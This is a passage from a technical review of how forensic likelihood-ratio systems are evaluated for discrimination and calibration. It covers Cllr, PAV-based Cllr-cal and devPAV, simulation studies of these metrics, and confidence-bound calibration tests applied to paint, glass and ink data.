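Take a user with prior odds θ who regards both kinds of error as equally bad. She accepts H1 when the posterior odds are at least 1, which means when the LR is at least 1/θ. Her error rate is

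P(H1) × P_miss + P(H2) × P_fa,

where P(H1) = θ/(1 + θ) and both error rates are taken at the threshold 1/θ. Now plot this error rate against the natural logarithm of θ, for every possible θ. Cllr is the area under this curve divided by the area under the corresponding curve for a system that always returns LR = 1.

This is because a same-source comparison produces a miss for every user whose prior odds θ are below 1/LR, and each miss counts with weight θ/(1 + θ). Integrating this weight over log θ, from minus infinity to −log LR, gives ln(1 + 1/LR), which is the penalty in the formula apart from the base of the logarithm. The same calculation for a different-source comparison gives ln(1 + LR).

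Without evidence (LR = 1), a user chooses the hypothesis with the higher prior probability, so the error rate equals the smaller of the two prior probabilities. The area under that curve is 2 ln 2, or 1.386. For the six comparisons above, the error rate at even prior odds is 1/3, compared with 1/2 for LR = 1, and the area under the curve is 1.020. The ratio of the two areas is again 0.736.

The measure also covers users who consider one kind of error worse than the other, because each of them decides exactly like some user who weighs both errors equally but has different prior odds. Users with extreme prior odds count for little, however. When the prior odds are 1 to 999, someone with no evidence is wrong only one time in 1,000, so there is little area under the curve to gain or lose. Users whose prior odds are more extreme than 100 to 1 in either direction account for only 1.4% of the reference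 area.

This makes Cllr insensitive to some serious faults. A system could have nearly perfect LRs but return 10,000 in five of every 1,000 different-source comparisons, 50 times as often as the 1/k bound allows. Each of these errors carries a penalty of 13.3, but averaging over all comparisons leaves Cllr at only about 0.033, which would usually pass for an excellent result.

### Separating calibration from discrimination with PAV

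A Cllr of 0.736 may reflect poor discrimination, poor calibration or both. To separate them, Brümmer and du Preez compare the stated LRs with the best LRs the system could have given without changing their order, which the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm finds.

The refitting procedure sorts the comparisons by increasing LR and calculates the proportion that are same-source at each value. If the stated LRs rank the evidence well, these proportions should rise with the LR. Wherever a proportion is lower than the one before it, the procedure pools the two groups and assigns both the combined group's same-source proportion. It repeats this until none of the proportions decrease. The final proportions are posterior probabilities for the test set. Converting them to odds and dividing by the ratio of same-source to different-source comparisons in the test gives the refitted LRs.

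In the example that ratio is 3 to 3, so the odds are already LRs:

| Stated LR | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source comparisons | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Different-source comparisons | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Proportion same-source | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Proportion after pooling | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Refitted LR | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | infinity |

The proportion of same-source comparisons decreases only once, from 1 at the stated value 1/2 to 1/2 at the stated value 2. Pooling the two groups gives two same-source comparisons and one different-source comparison, so the proportion becomes 2/3 and the refitted LR is 2.

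Cllr-min is the Cllr of the refitted LRs. The comparisons with LRs of 0 and infinity now contribute nothing. In the pooled group, each of the two same-source comparisons contributes 0.585 and the one different-source comparison contributes 1.585. The mean is 0.390 for same-source comparisons and 0.528 for different-source comparisons, so Cllr-min, the average of the two, is 0.459. The part of Cllr due to miscalibration, Cllr-cal, is 0.736 − 0.459 = 0.277. The refitted LRs supply 0.541 bits and the stated ones 0.264, so miscalibration loses about half of the information the system could have given its user.

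*Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, discussed below, points out that the same PAV-refitted LRs minimise every proper scoring rule at every prior. There is therefore no need to choose a rule before refitting.

The zeros and infinities at the ends show the risk of using the refitted LRs in a case. PAV assigns infinity to 8 because the single comparison with that value happened to be same-source. If a different-source comparison later received an 8, the penalty would be infinite. PAV also fits chance patterns in the test data, so even a calibrated system usually has a Cllr-cal somewhat above zero.

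Brümmer and du Preez tried the method on scores from three teams' speaker-recognition systems. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024), a review of published values that keeps the best result for each dataset, lists a Cllr of 0.379 and a Cllr-min of 0.366 for that experiment. Miscalibration thus accounted for only 0.013, or about 3% of the cost.

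Similar results are possible on recordings from a later evaluation. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer recalibrated a system on about 427,000 comparisons from NIST's 2008 evaluation and tested it on ten million from 2010. Over the 25 combinations of recording lengths, the mean Cllr was 0.375 with their Gaussian method and 0.376 with logistic regression, compared with a mean Cllr-min of 0.370. However, both sets of recordings came from the same evaluation series, so this was an easier test than applying the system to recordings of another kind.

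The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Assessing LR system performance*, a guide to the institute's software, shows how different faults affect the measures. It starts with a well-calibrated system tested on about 1,000 simulated comparisons, and then alters all of its LRs in the same way:

| Change to every LR | Cllr | Cllr-min | Cllr-cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.022 |
| Multiplied by 100 | 2.000 | 0.485 | 1.515 |
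| Divided by 100 | 2.128 | 0.485 | 1.643 |
| Squared | 0.606 | 0.485 | 0.121 |
| Square root taken | 0.586 | 0.485 | 0.101 |

Cllr-min stays the same because none of the alterations changes the order of the LRs. Multiplying or dividing by 100 makes the system much worse than one that always returns 1. Squaring does far less damage, even though it turns an LR of 1,000 into a million, because most of the LRs in this test are modest. Cllr-cal therefore measures the average damage at even prior odds, not how far the LRs are off or which ones are off.

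### Plots, and what they can hide

The simplest remedy is to plot the refitted log LRs against the stated ones. As in a reliability diagram, stated values are too large for points below the diagonal and too small for points above it. In the worked example, the stated value 1/2 has a refitted value of 2, so its point lies above the diagonal.

An empirical cross-entropy plot instead shows what the errors cost users with different prior odds. It repeats the calculation of Cllr for each prior. At prior odds θ, the height of the curve is

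P(H1) × mean of log₂(1 + 1/(θ × LR)) over same-source comparisons + P(H2) × mean of log₂(1 + θ × LR) over different-source comparisons.

At θ = 1 this is Cllr. The plot normally has three curves, one for the stated LRs, one for the LRs refitted by PAV, and one for a system that always returns 1. The gap between the first two is the loss due to miscalibration. For the six comparisons, the heights at even prior odds are 0.736, 0.459 and 1. At prior odds of 1 to 10 they are 0.343, 0.236 and 0.439. Where the first curve rises above the third, users with those prior odds would do better to ignore the system.

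This happens to the nearly perfect system that returns 10,000 in five of 1,000 different-source comparisons. At prior odds of 1 to 1,000, those five alone give it an average penalty of 0.017, compared with 0.011 for always returning LR = 1. So the system does harm at the kind of prior odds a juror might have at the start of a case. The plot shows this, but all three curves are so close to zero there that a reader may well miss it. In a related plot of error rates, Brümmer and de Villiers avoid this problem by dividing each rate by that of the system that always returns 1. They also flag regions with fewer than 30 errors of either kind, where they consider the estimates unreliable.

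A Tippett plot shows the LRs themselves. One curve gives the percentage of same-source comparisons with an LR greater than each value, and the other does so for different-source comparisons. At LR = 1, the plot shows the rates of misleading evidence. In the worked example, one third of the different-source comparisons have LRs above 1, and one third of the same-source comparisons have LRs below 1.

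A Tippett plot has the advantage over a plot of misses against false alarms that it shows the actual LR values. Multiplying all LRs by 100, for example, moves both of its curves to the right by a factor of 100. Ramos-Castro and colleagues simulated three systems, two of which had the same curve of misses against false alarms but attached different LRs to the evidence. A Tippett plot distinguishes such systems.

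Calibration is harder to judge from a Tippett plot, because it depends on how often each LR value occurs under the two hypotheses, and the plot shows cumulative proportions. The 1/k bound sets a ceiling for the different-source curve, but violations can be hard to see because the important part of that curve is nearly flat on the usual percentage scale. For the faulty system above, the curve is at 0.5% just below an LR of 10,000, where at most 0.01% would be acceptable, but both values look like zero on a scale from 0 to 100.

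### Calibrated in one range and not in another

Cllr gives too much weight to the wrong comparisons if most of a system's users need very high LRs before they act, as NIST pointed out in its 2012 plan. Most different-source comparisons score too low for anyone to accept them as same-source, yet they strongly influence Cllr. NIST therefore suggested a variant that leaves out all scores below the threshold at which the system misses 10% of same-source comparisons.

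Another option is to replace the even prior odds with those relevant to the application. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) develops this idea and uses it both to score a system and to recalibrate it. Every proper scoring rule amounts to a set of weights on decision thresholds, as in the area calculation for Cllr. Changing the prior shifts these weights by an amount that depends on the rule.

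Suppose we want good LRs near the threshold of 999 and so use prior odds of 1 to 999. Under the logarithmic score, the weight is spread over thresholds between 1 and 999 and is greatest at the square root of 999, about 32. Under the Brier score, the weight is concentrated much nearer the target and peaks at about 500. With suitable prior odds, the Brier score can therefore be more sensitive than the logarithmic score at high thresholds, although it is less sensitive at even prior odds.

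The choice matters because the usual recalibration method fits a straight line, multiplying each score by one constant and adding another to obtain the log LR. If the correct relationship between scores and log LRs is curved, no straight line fits it everywhere, and improving the fit for large LRs worsens it for small ones.

The 2013 paper shows this with a system entered in NIST's 2012 evaluation. It fits the two constants on about 120 million scores from earlier evaluations and tests the fit on about 80 million new ones, using NIST's average cost at thresholds of 99 and 999. The Brier score and a second rule that also emphasises high thresholds give lower costs than the logarithmic score, and their results depend less on the exact prior. A comparison with PAV shows why. The LRs fitted with the logarithmic score are closer to the PAV values at low thresholds, while those fitted with the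 Brier score are closer at NIST's thresholds.

Which version is better calibrated depends on the threshold. A bank that screens callers at a threshold of 999 should prefer the second, while an investigator deciding whether a voice comparison is worth following up may prefer the first. Brümmer and de Villiers therefore check calibration separately at each threshold. At a minimum, decisions based on the system's LRs should not have a higher cost than decisions based on LR = 1, and a system that fails this test at some threshold is badly calibrated there.

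The test requires more comparisons at higher thresholds. By the 1/k bound, obtaining 30 false alarms from a calibrated system at a threshold of 999 takes at least about 30,000 different-source comparisons. Speaker recognition can supply this many because each recording can be paired with recordings of every other speaker. A thousand speakers with one recording each give 499,500 different-source pairs. However, these pairs are not independent, since one unusual voice appears in 999 of them, and pairing different speakers adds no same-source pairs.

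### What counts as a good Cllr

Cllr has a clear meaning at 0 and 1 but not in between. For a calibrated Gaussian system, it can be calculated from the equal error rate. The example with σ = 3 had an equal error rate of 6.7%, which corresponds to a Cllr of 0.24, and an equal error rate of 15.9% corresponds to 0.51. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer found that this relationship predicted Cllr-min to within about 2% in their 25 conditions. It gives some help in interpreting intermediate values, but only for discrimination and only where scores are roughly Gaussian.

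Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated or partly automated LR systems from April 2006 to October 2022. Of these, 80 reported Cllr, and 45 of those also reported Cllr-min. In speaker recognition, 93% of the publications reported Cllr, but in DNA analysis none did. One explanation the reviewers suggest is that good DNA samples discriminate so well that Cllr would be close to zero for every system.

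The values followed no clear pattern. Those for materials such as glass and paint were mostly below 0.4, and those for signatures were mainly around 0.6, as one might expect from how well each kind of evidence discriminates. For speaker recognition, the review lists values from 0.009, for a set of 297 Japanese men, to 0.98, for a set of 64 Chinese men. The reviewers kept only the best model for each dataset, so typical systems probably do worse than these figures suggest.

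The test data may matter more than the system. In one face-comparison study in the list, the best Cllr was 0.12 on the 2011 edition of an annual proficiency test and 1.66 on the 2020 edition. Van Lierop and colleagues conclude that the literature does not yet establish what a good Cllr is, and they call for public benchmark datasets. They also question whether Cllr should weight errors in both directions equally, since a court may regard a misleading LR of 100 against an innocent person as worse than a misleading LR of 1/100 in favour of a guilty one.

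Speaker recognition already has some shared data. Eight of the listed studies used a collection called forensic_eval_01, whose test part has 223 recordings of 61 speakers, and their Cllr values range from 0.208 to 0.674. Even on the same data, systems with similar Cllr values can have different faults. One study reported a Cllr of 0.674 with a Cllr-min of 0.658, and another a Cllr of 0.593 with a Cllr-min of 0.198. The first system could hardly tell the speakers apart, while the second could do so fairly well but its likelihood ratios were poorly calibrated. Recalibration could remove up to two thirds of the second system's Cllr and almost none of the first's.

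## Simulated systems: how well the calibration metrics themselves perform

With real data, nobody knows exactly how well calibrated a system is. If a test gives a Cllr-cal of 0.05, the system may be miscalibrated, or the result may be due to chance in the test set. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the distributions of the LRs under both hypotheses and so knows their calibration exactly. The researcher can then draw test sets of realistic size and see how each metric behaves on well-calibrated and poorly calibrated systems.

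In *Measuring calibration of likelihood-ratio systems*, Vergeer, van Schaik and Sjerps compared four calibration metrics on simulated LRs. The log LRs were Gaussian, so for a calibrated system the mean log LR when H1 is true determines the other parameters of the distributions. They varied this mean from 1 to 17 (in natural logarithms), which lowers the equal error rate from 24% to 0.18%. They used between 50 and 300 same-source comparisons. They then miscalibrated the sets by making all the LRs too large, too small, too extreme or too weak.

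Klomp (2024) used the same sizes of error in *Consistency Metrics for LR-Systems*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. She multiplied or divided every LR by 2.7 or 7.4 to make it too large or too small, and multiplied or divided every log LR by 1.5 or 2.5 to make it too extreme or too weak. For example, if the mean natural log LR is 6, a typical same-source LR is 403. Multiplying its logarithm by 2.5 raises the LR to about 3 million, and dividing its logarithm by 2.5 lowers the LR to 11.

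In a separate experiment, Vergeer and colleagues added a single misleading LR of excessive size to an otherwise calibrated set. They judged each metric by whether its values differed clearly between calibrated and miscalibrated systems, and whether they were similar for all calibrated systems, which would let users learn what a normal value looks like.

### Why averages and error rates fail

For a calibrated system, the mean LR is 1 when H2 is true, and the mean of 1/LR is 1 when H1 is true. One of the four metrics measures how far these two averages are from 1 in the test data. Vergeer and colleagues found that this metric performed poorly in many of their conditions. The theoretical explanation is that a few enormous LRs dominate the averages.

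How much a sample average varies depends on the mean of the squared values. For a calibrated system, v × P(LR = v | H2) equals P(LR = v | H1). Multiplying both sides by v and adding up over all values gives

mean of LR² when H2 is true = mean of LR when H1 is true.

Hannig and Iyer point out that this quantity is usually very large and can be infinite. LRs ought to be large when H1 is true, so the better a system discriminates, the less reliable the test becomes. For a calibrated Gaussian system the quantity is e raised to twice the mean log LR:

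| Mean log LR when H1 is true | Equal error rate | Mean of LR² when H2 is true | Different-source LRs above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 7.4 | 11.6% |
| 6 | 4.2% | 163,000 | 2.7% |
| 11 | 0.95% | 3.6 billion | 0.63% |
| 17 | 0.18% | 580 trillion | 0.12% |

With a mean log LR of 6, a tester would need about 16 million different-source comparisons to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.1.

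Smaller tests usually underestimate the mean LR under H2. For this system, half of that mean comes from LRs above 403, which occur in only about one in 3,800 different-source comparisons. A test with 900 different-source comparisons has a 79% chance of containing none of these LRs, and the average LR is then about 0.5 even though the system is perfectly calibrated. If all the LRs were twice as large as they should be, the average in those same tests would be about 1, and the system would seem perfectly calibrated. In the other 21% of tests, a single LR of 10,000 would add 11 to the average. For a system with a mean log LR of 17, half of the mean comes from LRs above 24 million, which occur about once in 360 million different-source comparisons.

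More data would not fully solve the problem. The observer who confused the faces of a die had a mean LR of exactly 1 under H2, and a miscalibrated system can even pass both parts of the test. Suppose a system's natural log LRs are normally distributed, with mean −6 and variance 12 for different-source comparisons and mean 1 and variance 2 for same-source comparisons. The mean LR under H2 and the mean of 1/LR under H1 are both exactly 1, but an LR of 403 is only 1.9 times as probable in same-source comparisons as in different-source ones.

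Vergeer and colleagues also rejected the rate of misleading evidence stronger than 2, which counts different-source LRs above 2 and same-source LRs below 1/2. By the 1/k bound, a calibrated system produces each of these at most half the time, but this limit is far too loose. With a mean log LR of 6, a calibrated system returns an LR above 2 in 2.7% of different-source comparisons. Multiplying all its LRs by 7.4 raises the rate only to 8.8%. Dividing their logarithms by 2.5, which makes the LRs too weak, lowers the rate to 1.3%, so the faulty system looks better than the calibrated one. A tester cannot use 2.7% as the standard either, because the correct rate depends on how well the system discriminates, as the last column of the table shows. The metric also cannot identify excessively strong misleading LRs, because it counts an LR of a million the same as an LR of 3.

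### How devPAV works

The other two metrics both compare the stated LRs with the ones that the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAV) refits to the test data. Cllr-cal is the resulting reduction in Cllr, while devPAV, which Vergeer and colleagues proposed, measures how far the stated LRs are from the refitted ones. Morrison describes the calculation:

1. Take the base-10 logarithms of the stated LRs and of the LRs that PAV assigns to them.
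2. Plot the refitted values against the stated ones, and join neighbouring points. Draw the diagonal, where the two are equal.
3. Keep only the range from the smallest same-source LR to the largest different-source LR, because the refitted values outside it are zero or infinite.
4. Add up the area between the line and the diagonal, and divide it by the length of the range.

The result is an average distance in powers of ten. A devPAV of 0.3 means the stated LRs are off by a factor of about 2 on average, and a devPAV of 2 means a factor of 100.

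For example, in the six comparisons used earlier to illustrate Cllr, the smallest same-source LR is 1/2, the largest different-source LR is 2, and PAV assigns an LR of 2 to both. On the log scale, the distance from the diagonal shrinks steadily from 0.602 at a stated LR of 1/2 to zero at a stated LR of 2, forming a triangle with an area of 0.181. Dividing this area by the length of the range, 0.602, gives a devPAV of 0.301, a factor of 2.

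The Netherlands Forensic Institute calculates both metrics for the simulated system that it alters in several ways:

| Change to every LR | Cllr-cal | devPAV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.022 | 0.12 |
| Multiplied by 100 | 1.515 | 1.95 |
| Divided by 100 | 1.643 | 2.05 |
| Squared | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| Square root taken | 0.101 | 0.49 |

When every LR is off by a factor of 100, devPAV is close to 2, which is the actual size of the error on a log10 scale. Cllr-cal is about 12 times as large when the LRs are multiplied by 100 as when they are squared, whereas devPAV is only 2.5 times as large. The metrics differ because Cllr-cal is an average over comparisons, so rare LRs have little effect on it. devPAV gives the range from 1,000 to 10,000 the same weight as the range from 1 to 10, however few comparisons fall in the higher range.

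This matters most for the planted misleading LR. For a calibrated system with a mean log LR of 6, tested on 300 same-source and 900 different-source comparisons, adding one different-source LR of a million increases Cllr by only about 0.011. But PAV typically pools the new value with some 190 same-source LRs below it and assigns them all an LR of about 580. The PAV line is then flat from a stated LR of about 100 up to a million, and devPAV rises to roughly 0.8. Whether this sensitivity is desirable depends on the purpose, because it exposes an error that could be disastrous in court but also lets one comparison in 1,200 largely determine the result.

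devPAV also leaves out every LR outside the range where the two groups overlap, including the largest same-source LRs. If the groups do not overlap at all, there is nothing to average, and the institute's code, which Klomp reprints, returns no value.

In simulations by Vergeer and colleagues, Cllr-cal did better than the averages and error rates, and devPAV matched or clearly outperformed Cllr-cal in almost all conditions. They recommend using both Cllr-cal and devPAV but prefer devPAV, and suggest repeating the comparison with non-Gaussian LRs.

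### Morrison's objection to PAV

Morrison argues that neither Cllr-cal nor devPAV really measures calibration if the system has already been properly recalibrated. A laboratory would normally recalibrate with a simple model, such as a straight line, fitted to one set of comparisons and tested on another. PAV, however, is fitted and scored on the same test set and requires only that the fitted curve never decrease, so it picks up chance patterns in that set. Cllr-min therefore describes a version of the system that nobody will use in a case and that would tend to do badly on new comparisons.

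To demonstrate this, Morrison drew scores from the two normal distributions in his earlier example, with means of 3 and 6. Each sample had 50 same-source scores and 1,225 different-source scores, the number of pairs that 50 sources can form. He used one sample to fit the recalibration model (either linear discriminant analysis or logistic regression) and a second to test it, and repeated this 10,000 times. Because he knew the true distributions, he could also calculate the expected Cllr with perfect calibration, which was 0.240. He calls the difference between a system's Cllr and this value the perfect metric of calibration, but it is available only in simulations.

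The Cllr values of the recalibrated systems were centred on 0.240, as they should be. The Cllr-min values were substantially lower, even though no system can do better than perfect calibration on average. Cllr-cal therefore tended to overestimate how miscalibrated the systems were, and so did devPAV.

The Netherlands Forensic Institute's example shows the same effect. Its scores come from two normal distributions for which perfect calibration gives an expected Cllr of about 0.51. The unaltered system had a Cllr of 0.508, and PAV reduced it to 0.485. Most of the Cllr-cal of 0.022 therefore probably comes from PAV overfitting, even though this test had about ten times as many same-source scores as Morrison's.

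Morrison then repeated the experiment with same-source scores that had a long tail of low values, a pattern common in real data. Perfect calibration now gave an expected Cllr of 0.461. The correct relationship between scores and log LRs was no longer a straight line, so the recalibrated systems were truly miscalibrated, and their Cllr was usually above 0.461. Morrison later reported that his bi-Gaussian recalibration method handles such scores.

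Refitting the test data with a simple model instead of PAV can reduce overfitting. Morrison notes that Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer did this with logistic regression after seeing PAV overfit small sets of speaker-recognition data. In his own simulations, refitting with linear discriminant analysis gave differences in Cllr spread almost evenly around zero, even for the skewed scores, which were miscalibrated. Refitting a straight line cannot reveal that the relationship is curved, while PAV can detect the curve but also responds to noise.

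Morrison also repeated the part of Vergeer and colleagues' study that used calibrated systems, with every combination of four mean log LRs (1, 6, 11 and 17) and three numbers of same-source comparisons (50, 100 and 300). A good metric should have the same average value for all these systems, but the median Cllr-cal varied 27-fold across the distributions and the median devPAV fivefold.

The two metrics moved in opposite directions as discrimination improved. Cllr-cal fell because the expected Cllr shrank from 0.710 to 0.007. devPAV rose, which Morrison tentatively attributes to the shrinking overlap between the two groups, since fewer comparisons then determine the result. He concedes that the system with a mean of 17 is rather extreme and may make the comparison somewhat unfair. Even so, no single cut-off for either metric can separate well-calibrated systems from badly calibrated ones.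 A Cllr-cal of 0.02 would be a small part of the total Cllr for the weakest of these systems, but nearly three times the expected total for the strongest.

### How far the objection reaches

Morrison's claim applies only to systems that a laboratory has already recalibrated with a simple model and wants to use in a case. It does not cover systems that have not been recalibrated, research and development, or the choice between several systems. He accepts that the problem is smaller with very large data sets, but forensic laboratories rarely have them.

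For casework, he argues that no calibration metric is necessary. He says the laboratory should instead show that it used a suitable recalibration model and suitable data, and that a Cllr above 1 or a plot of the LRs would expose any gross failure. But in the Netherlands Forensic Institute's example, squaring all the LRs raised Cllr to only 0.606, which casts doubt on the value of that threshold. A plot might reveal the error, but somebody would have to judge it by eye. Morrison's skewed scores also show that a standard recalibration model can leave some miscalibration.

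His simulations suggest that the metrics are better used to compare a real system with simulated calibrated ones. A tester can simulate many calibrated systems with the same discrimination and number of comparisons as the real test, run them through the same recalibration procedure, and calculate Cllr-cal or devPAV for each. If the real system's value is higher than nearly all the simulated values, overfitting and sampling noise are unlikely to explain it. Consistency bars on a reliability diagram use the same idea. The method requires an assumption about the shape of the LR distributions, which is a weakness when the real ones are far from Gaussian.

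Forensic researchers have continued to use Cllr-cal. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) defines calibration loss as Cllr-cal, and *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026), which uses neural networks to compare glass, describes it as the usual measure of calibration error. In a typical run, the best of these glass models had a Cllr of 0.0225, of which 0.007, or about 30%, was calibration error. For an earlier model trained on similar glass data, the share was about 70%. Morrison's results suggest that part of the 0.007 may be overfitting. This matters less when comparing the two models, provided that their test sets were of similar size.

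By contrast, *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (2026) states that PAV overestimates the cost that would remain after perfect calibration, and so underestimates the calibration loss. The disagreement seems to come from the choice of reference. PAV can only produce a non-decreasing curve, so it leaves more cost than an ideal fit to the test data without this restriction. Morrison's reference is the average cost that a perfectly calibrated system would have on new data. This is more relevant to a laboratory that wants to know how its system will perform in the next case, and his simulations show that PAV's cost is usually below it when the test set is small.

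### LRs with more realistic distributions

Klomp followed the suggestion to go beyond Gaussian LRs. Her thesis, which uses the word "consistency" for calibration, compares Cllr-cal, devPAV and a metric based on confidence bounds for miscalibration. Her version of devPAV smooths the steps in the PAV curve, but it performed almost the same as the original on Gaussian LRs.

She started with seven sets of LRs from real comparisons: five for marks on cartridge case primers, one for gunshot residue and one for petrol. From each set she kept only the different-source LRs and fitted a smooth curve to their distribution. Multiplying the height of each point on this curve by its LR gives the distribution that the same-source LRs must have if the system is calibrated. The areas under the two curves usually differed, so she stretched or compressed the log-LR scale in small steps until they nearly matched.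 She then drew new LRs from both curves. The new LRs were calibrated by construction, apart from small approximation errors, but kept some of the irregular shape of real data.

The test systems were therefore still simulated, and they were less varied than one would expect from the number of data sets. Two of the five firearm sets are the same as two others, except that their most extreme LRs are capped.

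Klomp added a Gaussian set to the seven, spoiled each of the eight in eight ways, and calculated the metrics on 1,000 simulated test sets for every version. For each metric, she took the middle 90% of its values for the calibrated system and for each spoiled one, and measured how much the two ranges overlapped. An overlap of zero means that the metric separates the systems completely. These are the averages over all eight sets:

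| Same-source and different-source comparisons | Cllr-cal | devPAV | Confidence-bound metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 150 | 18.2% | 29.1% | not usable |
| 150 and 450 | 3.1% | 13.0% | 12.8% |
| 300 and 900 | 0.3% | 4.4% | 5.8% |

Cllr-cal separated the systems best on average at every size. The one clear exception was a capped firearm set with 50 same-source comparisons, where the overlap was about 21% for Cllr-cal and 11% for devPAV.

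This is the reverse of what Vergeer and colleagues found, and the shape of the LR distributions does not explain it. Cllr-cal also performed better on Klomp's Gaussian set, with an overlap of 10.4% at the middle size, compared with 19.0% for the original devPAV. However, her Gaussian systems all had a mean log LR of 6, while Vergeer and colleagues used a wide range of means. She also left out the single excessive LR, the kind of error to which devPAV should be most sensitive.

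That sensitivity may have worsened devPAV's results in her tests. For the two pairs of firearm sets that differ only in the caps, devPAV's overlap at the middle size was below 4% with caps and about 25% without them. Cllr-cal's overlap was at most 2.2% with or without caps. Without caps, a few extreme LRs can extend the range over which devPAV averages, making its value vary a good deal between test sets. A laboratory that caps its LRs, as many do to avoid claiming more than their data support, would probably find devPAV more dependable.

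Klomp's results are closer to the earlier simulations on whether calibrated systems have similar values. She compared the ranges of values for calibrated systems across the three test sizes, and here a large overlap is desirable. The ranges overlapped by 92% for devPAV but only 25% for Cllr-cal, mainly because Cllr-cal was much higher in the small tests. She pooled the data sets for this comparison, so differences between them may hide some of the effect of test size on devPAV.

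When she instead held test size constant and compared calibrated systems from different data sets, devPAV was clearly better only in the small tests, where its overlap was 78% and the other metric's was 60%. In the large tests, the overlap was about 54% for both. The normal value of either metric therefore depends on both the kind of evidence and the number of comparisons, much as Morrison found for Gaussian systems.

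These results favour Cllr-cal for choosing between versions of a system on the same test data. devPAV is easier to interpret across tests of different sizes, and it gives the typical error as a factor. The confidence-bound metric was no better than devPAV at separating the systems, and in the small tests Klomp often could not calculate the bounds. But she had to average the estimated errors over all LR ranges to get a single number, which discards the method's main advantage. For each range, such as LRs between 1,000 and 10,000, the method estimates how far the LRs overstate the evidence and how uncertain that estimate is.

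## Paint, glass, ink and fingerprints: testing calibration with confidence bounds

An expert who reports an LR of 12,000 needs to know whether the system's LRs of roughly that size are right. Hannig and Iyer's test, which Klomp condensed into her confidence-bound metric, checks this by treating each range of LRs separately. Cllr-cal and devPAV do not check it, because they average over LRs of all sizes. Hannig and Iyer tried their test on published data for car paint, glass, ink and fingerprints.

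### From single values to ranges

In a calibrated system, P(LR = v | H1) = v × P(LR = v | H2) for every value v. A test seldom produces exactly the same LR twice, so nobody can check this one value at a time. Adding up both sides over all values between a and b gives a condition that a tester can check:

P(a < LR < b | H1) = mean under H2 of the LR, counting LRs outside the range as 0.

Call the left-hand side L and the right-hand side R. The calibration discrepancy for the range is

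d = log₁₀ L − log₁₀ R.

It is zero if the system is calibrated. A value of −2 means that LRs in this range are on average 100 times too large, and +2 that they are 100 times too small.

Suppose a test has 100 same-source comparisons, of which 20 have LRs between 100 and 1,000. It also has 1,000 different-source comparisons, of which five fall in that range, with LRs of 150, 200, 350, 500 and 800. Then L is 20/100 = 0.2. The five LRs add up to 2,000, so R is 2,000/1,000 = 2, and d is −1. The system overstates the evidence tenfold. An LR in this range is 0.2/0.005 = 40 times as frequent in same-source comparisons as in different-source ones, but the five different-source LRs average 400.

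If the range runs from zero to infinity, the condition becomes the familiar rule that the mean LR is 1 when H2 is true. Within a bounded range, no LR can exceed b, so a few enormous values cannot dominate the average. But d is only an average over the range, so LRs that are too large at one end can cancel out LRs that are too small at the other.

To estimate R, Hannig and Iyer rewrite it using S(x), the probability that a different-source LR exceeds x. Integration by parts gives

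R = a × S(a) − b × S(b) + the area under S between a and b.

The whole test therefore needs only two curves, which show how often same-source and different-source LRs exceed each value.

### How the confidence bounds work

A finite test can only estimate these curves. Hannig and Iyer describe the uncertainty with generalized fiducial inference, which produces a spread of plausible values much as a Bayesian analysis does, but without a prior.

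In the example, the true probability that a different-source LR exceeds the fifth-largest of the 1,000 is unknown. But whatever the distribution of the LRs, that probability behaves like the fifth-smallest of 1,000 random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The method therefore draws 1,000 such numbers, sorts them, pairs them with the sorted LRs and joins the points with straight lines. This gives one curve that could have produced the data. A second draw gives a curve for the same-source LRs, and the two curves together give one value of d for each range. Repeating this many times shows how much d could vary. Klomp used 100 repetitions.

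In the example, the draws for the fifth-largest different-source LR mostly lie between 0.0016 and 0.010, so the upper end is more than six times the lower. For the 20th-largest of the 100 same-source LRs, the draws mostly lie between about 0.13 and 0.28, and the upper end is about twice the lower. Large different-source LRs are rare, so they usually contribute most of the uncertainty, even though the test has ten times as many different-source comparisons.

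The pointwise bounds enclose the middle 95% of the values of d in one range. They suit a case that concerns a single reported LR. Hannig and Iyer recommend simultaneous bounds for judging a whole system. These are wide enough that 95% of the simulated sets of values lie inside them in every range. Their plots for paint use nine ranges, each covering a factor of ten. If the results in the nine ranges were independent, a perfectly calibrated system would have a 37% chance of falling outside the pointwise bounds in at least one range.

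Bounds that include zero are evidence of good calibration only if they are narrow, because wide bounds mean there is too little data to tell.

### The four datasets

Hannig and Iyer measure discrimination by the area under the ROC curve. For each threshold, this curve plots the share of same-source comparisons with LRs above the threshold against the share of different-source comparisons with LRs above it. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen same-source LR is larger than a randomly chosen different-source one. It is 0.5 for no discrimination and 1 for perfect discrimination.

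The paint data come from 36 cars. Chemists analysed three portions of each sample for eight organic compounds and expressed seven of them as ratios to the eighth, styrene. The system calculates an LR for each ratio and multiplies the seven LRs together. Its area under the curve is 0.982, so it separates the two kinds of comparison very well. For a reported LR of 12,000, however, the pointwise bounds on d are roughly −3 and −5, an overstatement by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The actual LR is therefore between about 12, which favours a common source, and 0.12, which favours different sources by about 8 to 1.

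The multiplication may explain much of this. It is correct only if the seven ratios are independent under each hypothesis, but they all have styrene as the denominator, so one unusual styrene reading shifts them all. The system would then count much the same evidence several times.

The glass data come from 200 objects, with 12 fragments from each and seven ratios of chemical elements to oxygen. The area under the curve is 0.958. The system appears to understate the evidence for LRs below 10 and to overstate it between 10 and 1,000. There are too few data above 1,000 for an estimate. This matters because a few different-source comparisons had very high LRs, and these errors could do the most harm in court.

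The system for comparing inks is the best calibrated of the four, although it has the poorest discrimination, with an area under the curve of 0.94. It uses three colour coordinates, measured ten times for each of 40 inks. Zero lies within the bounds or just outside them in every range.

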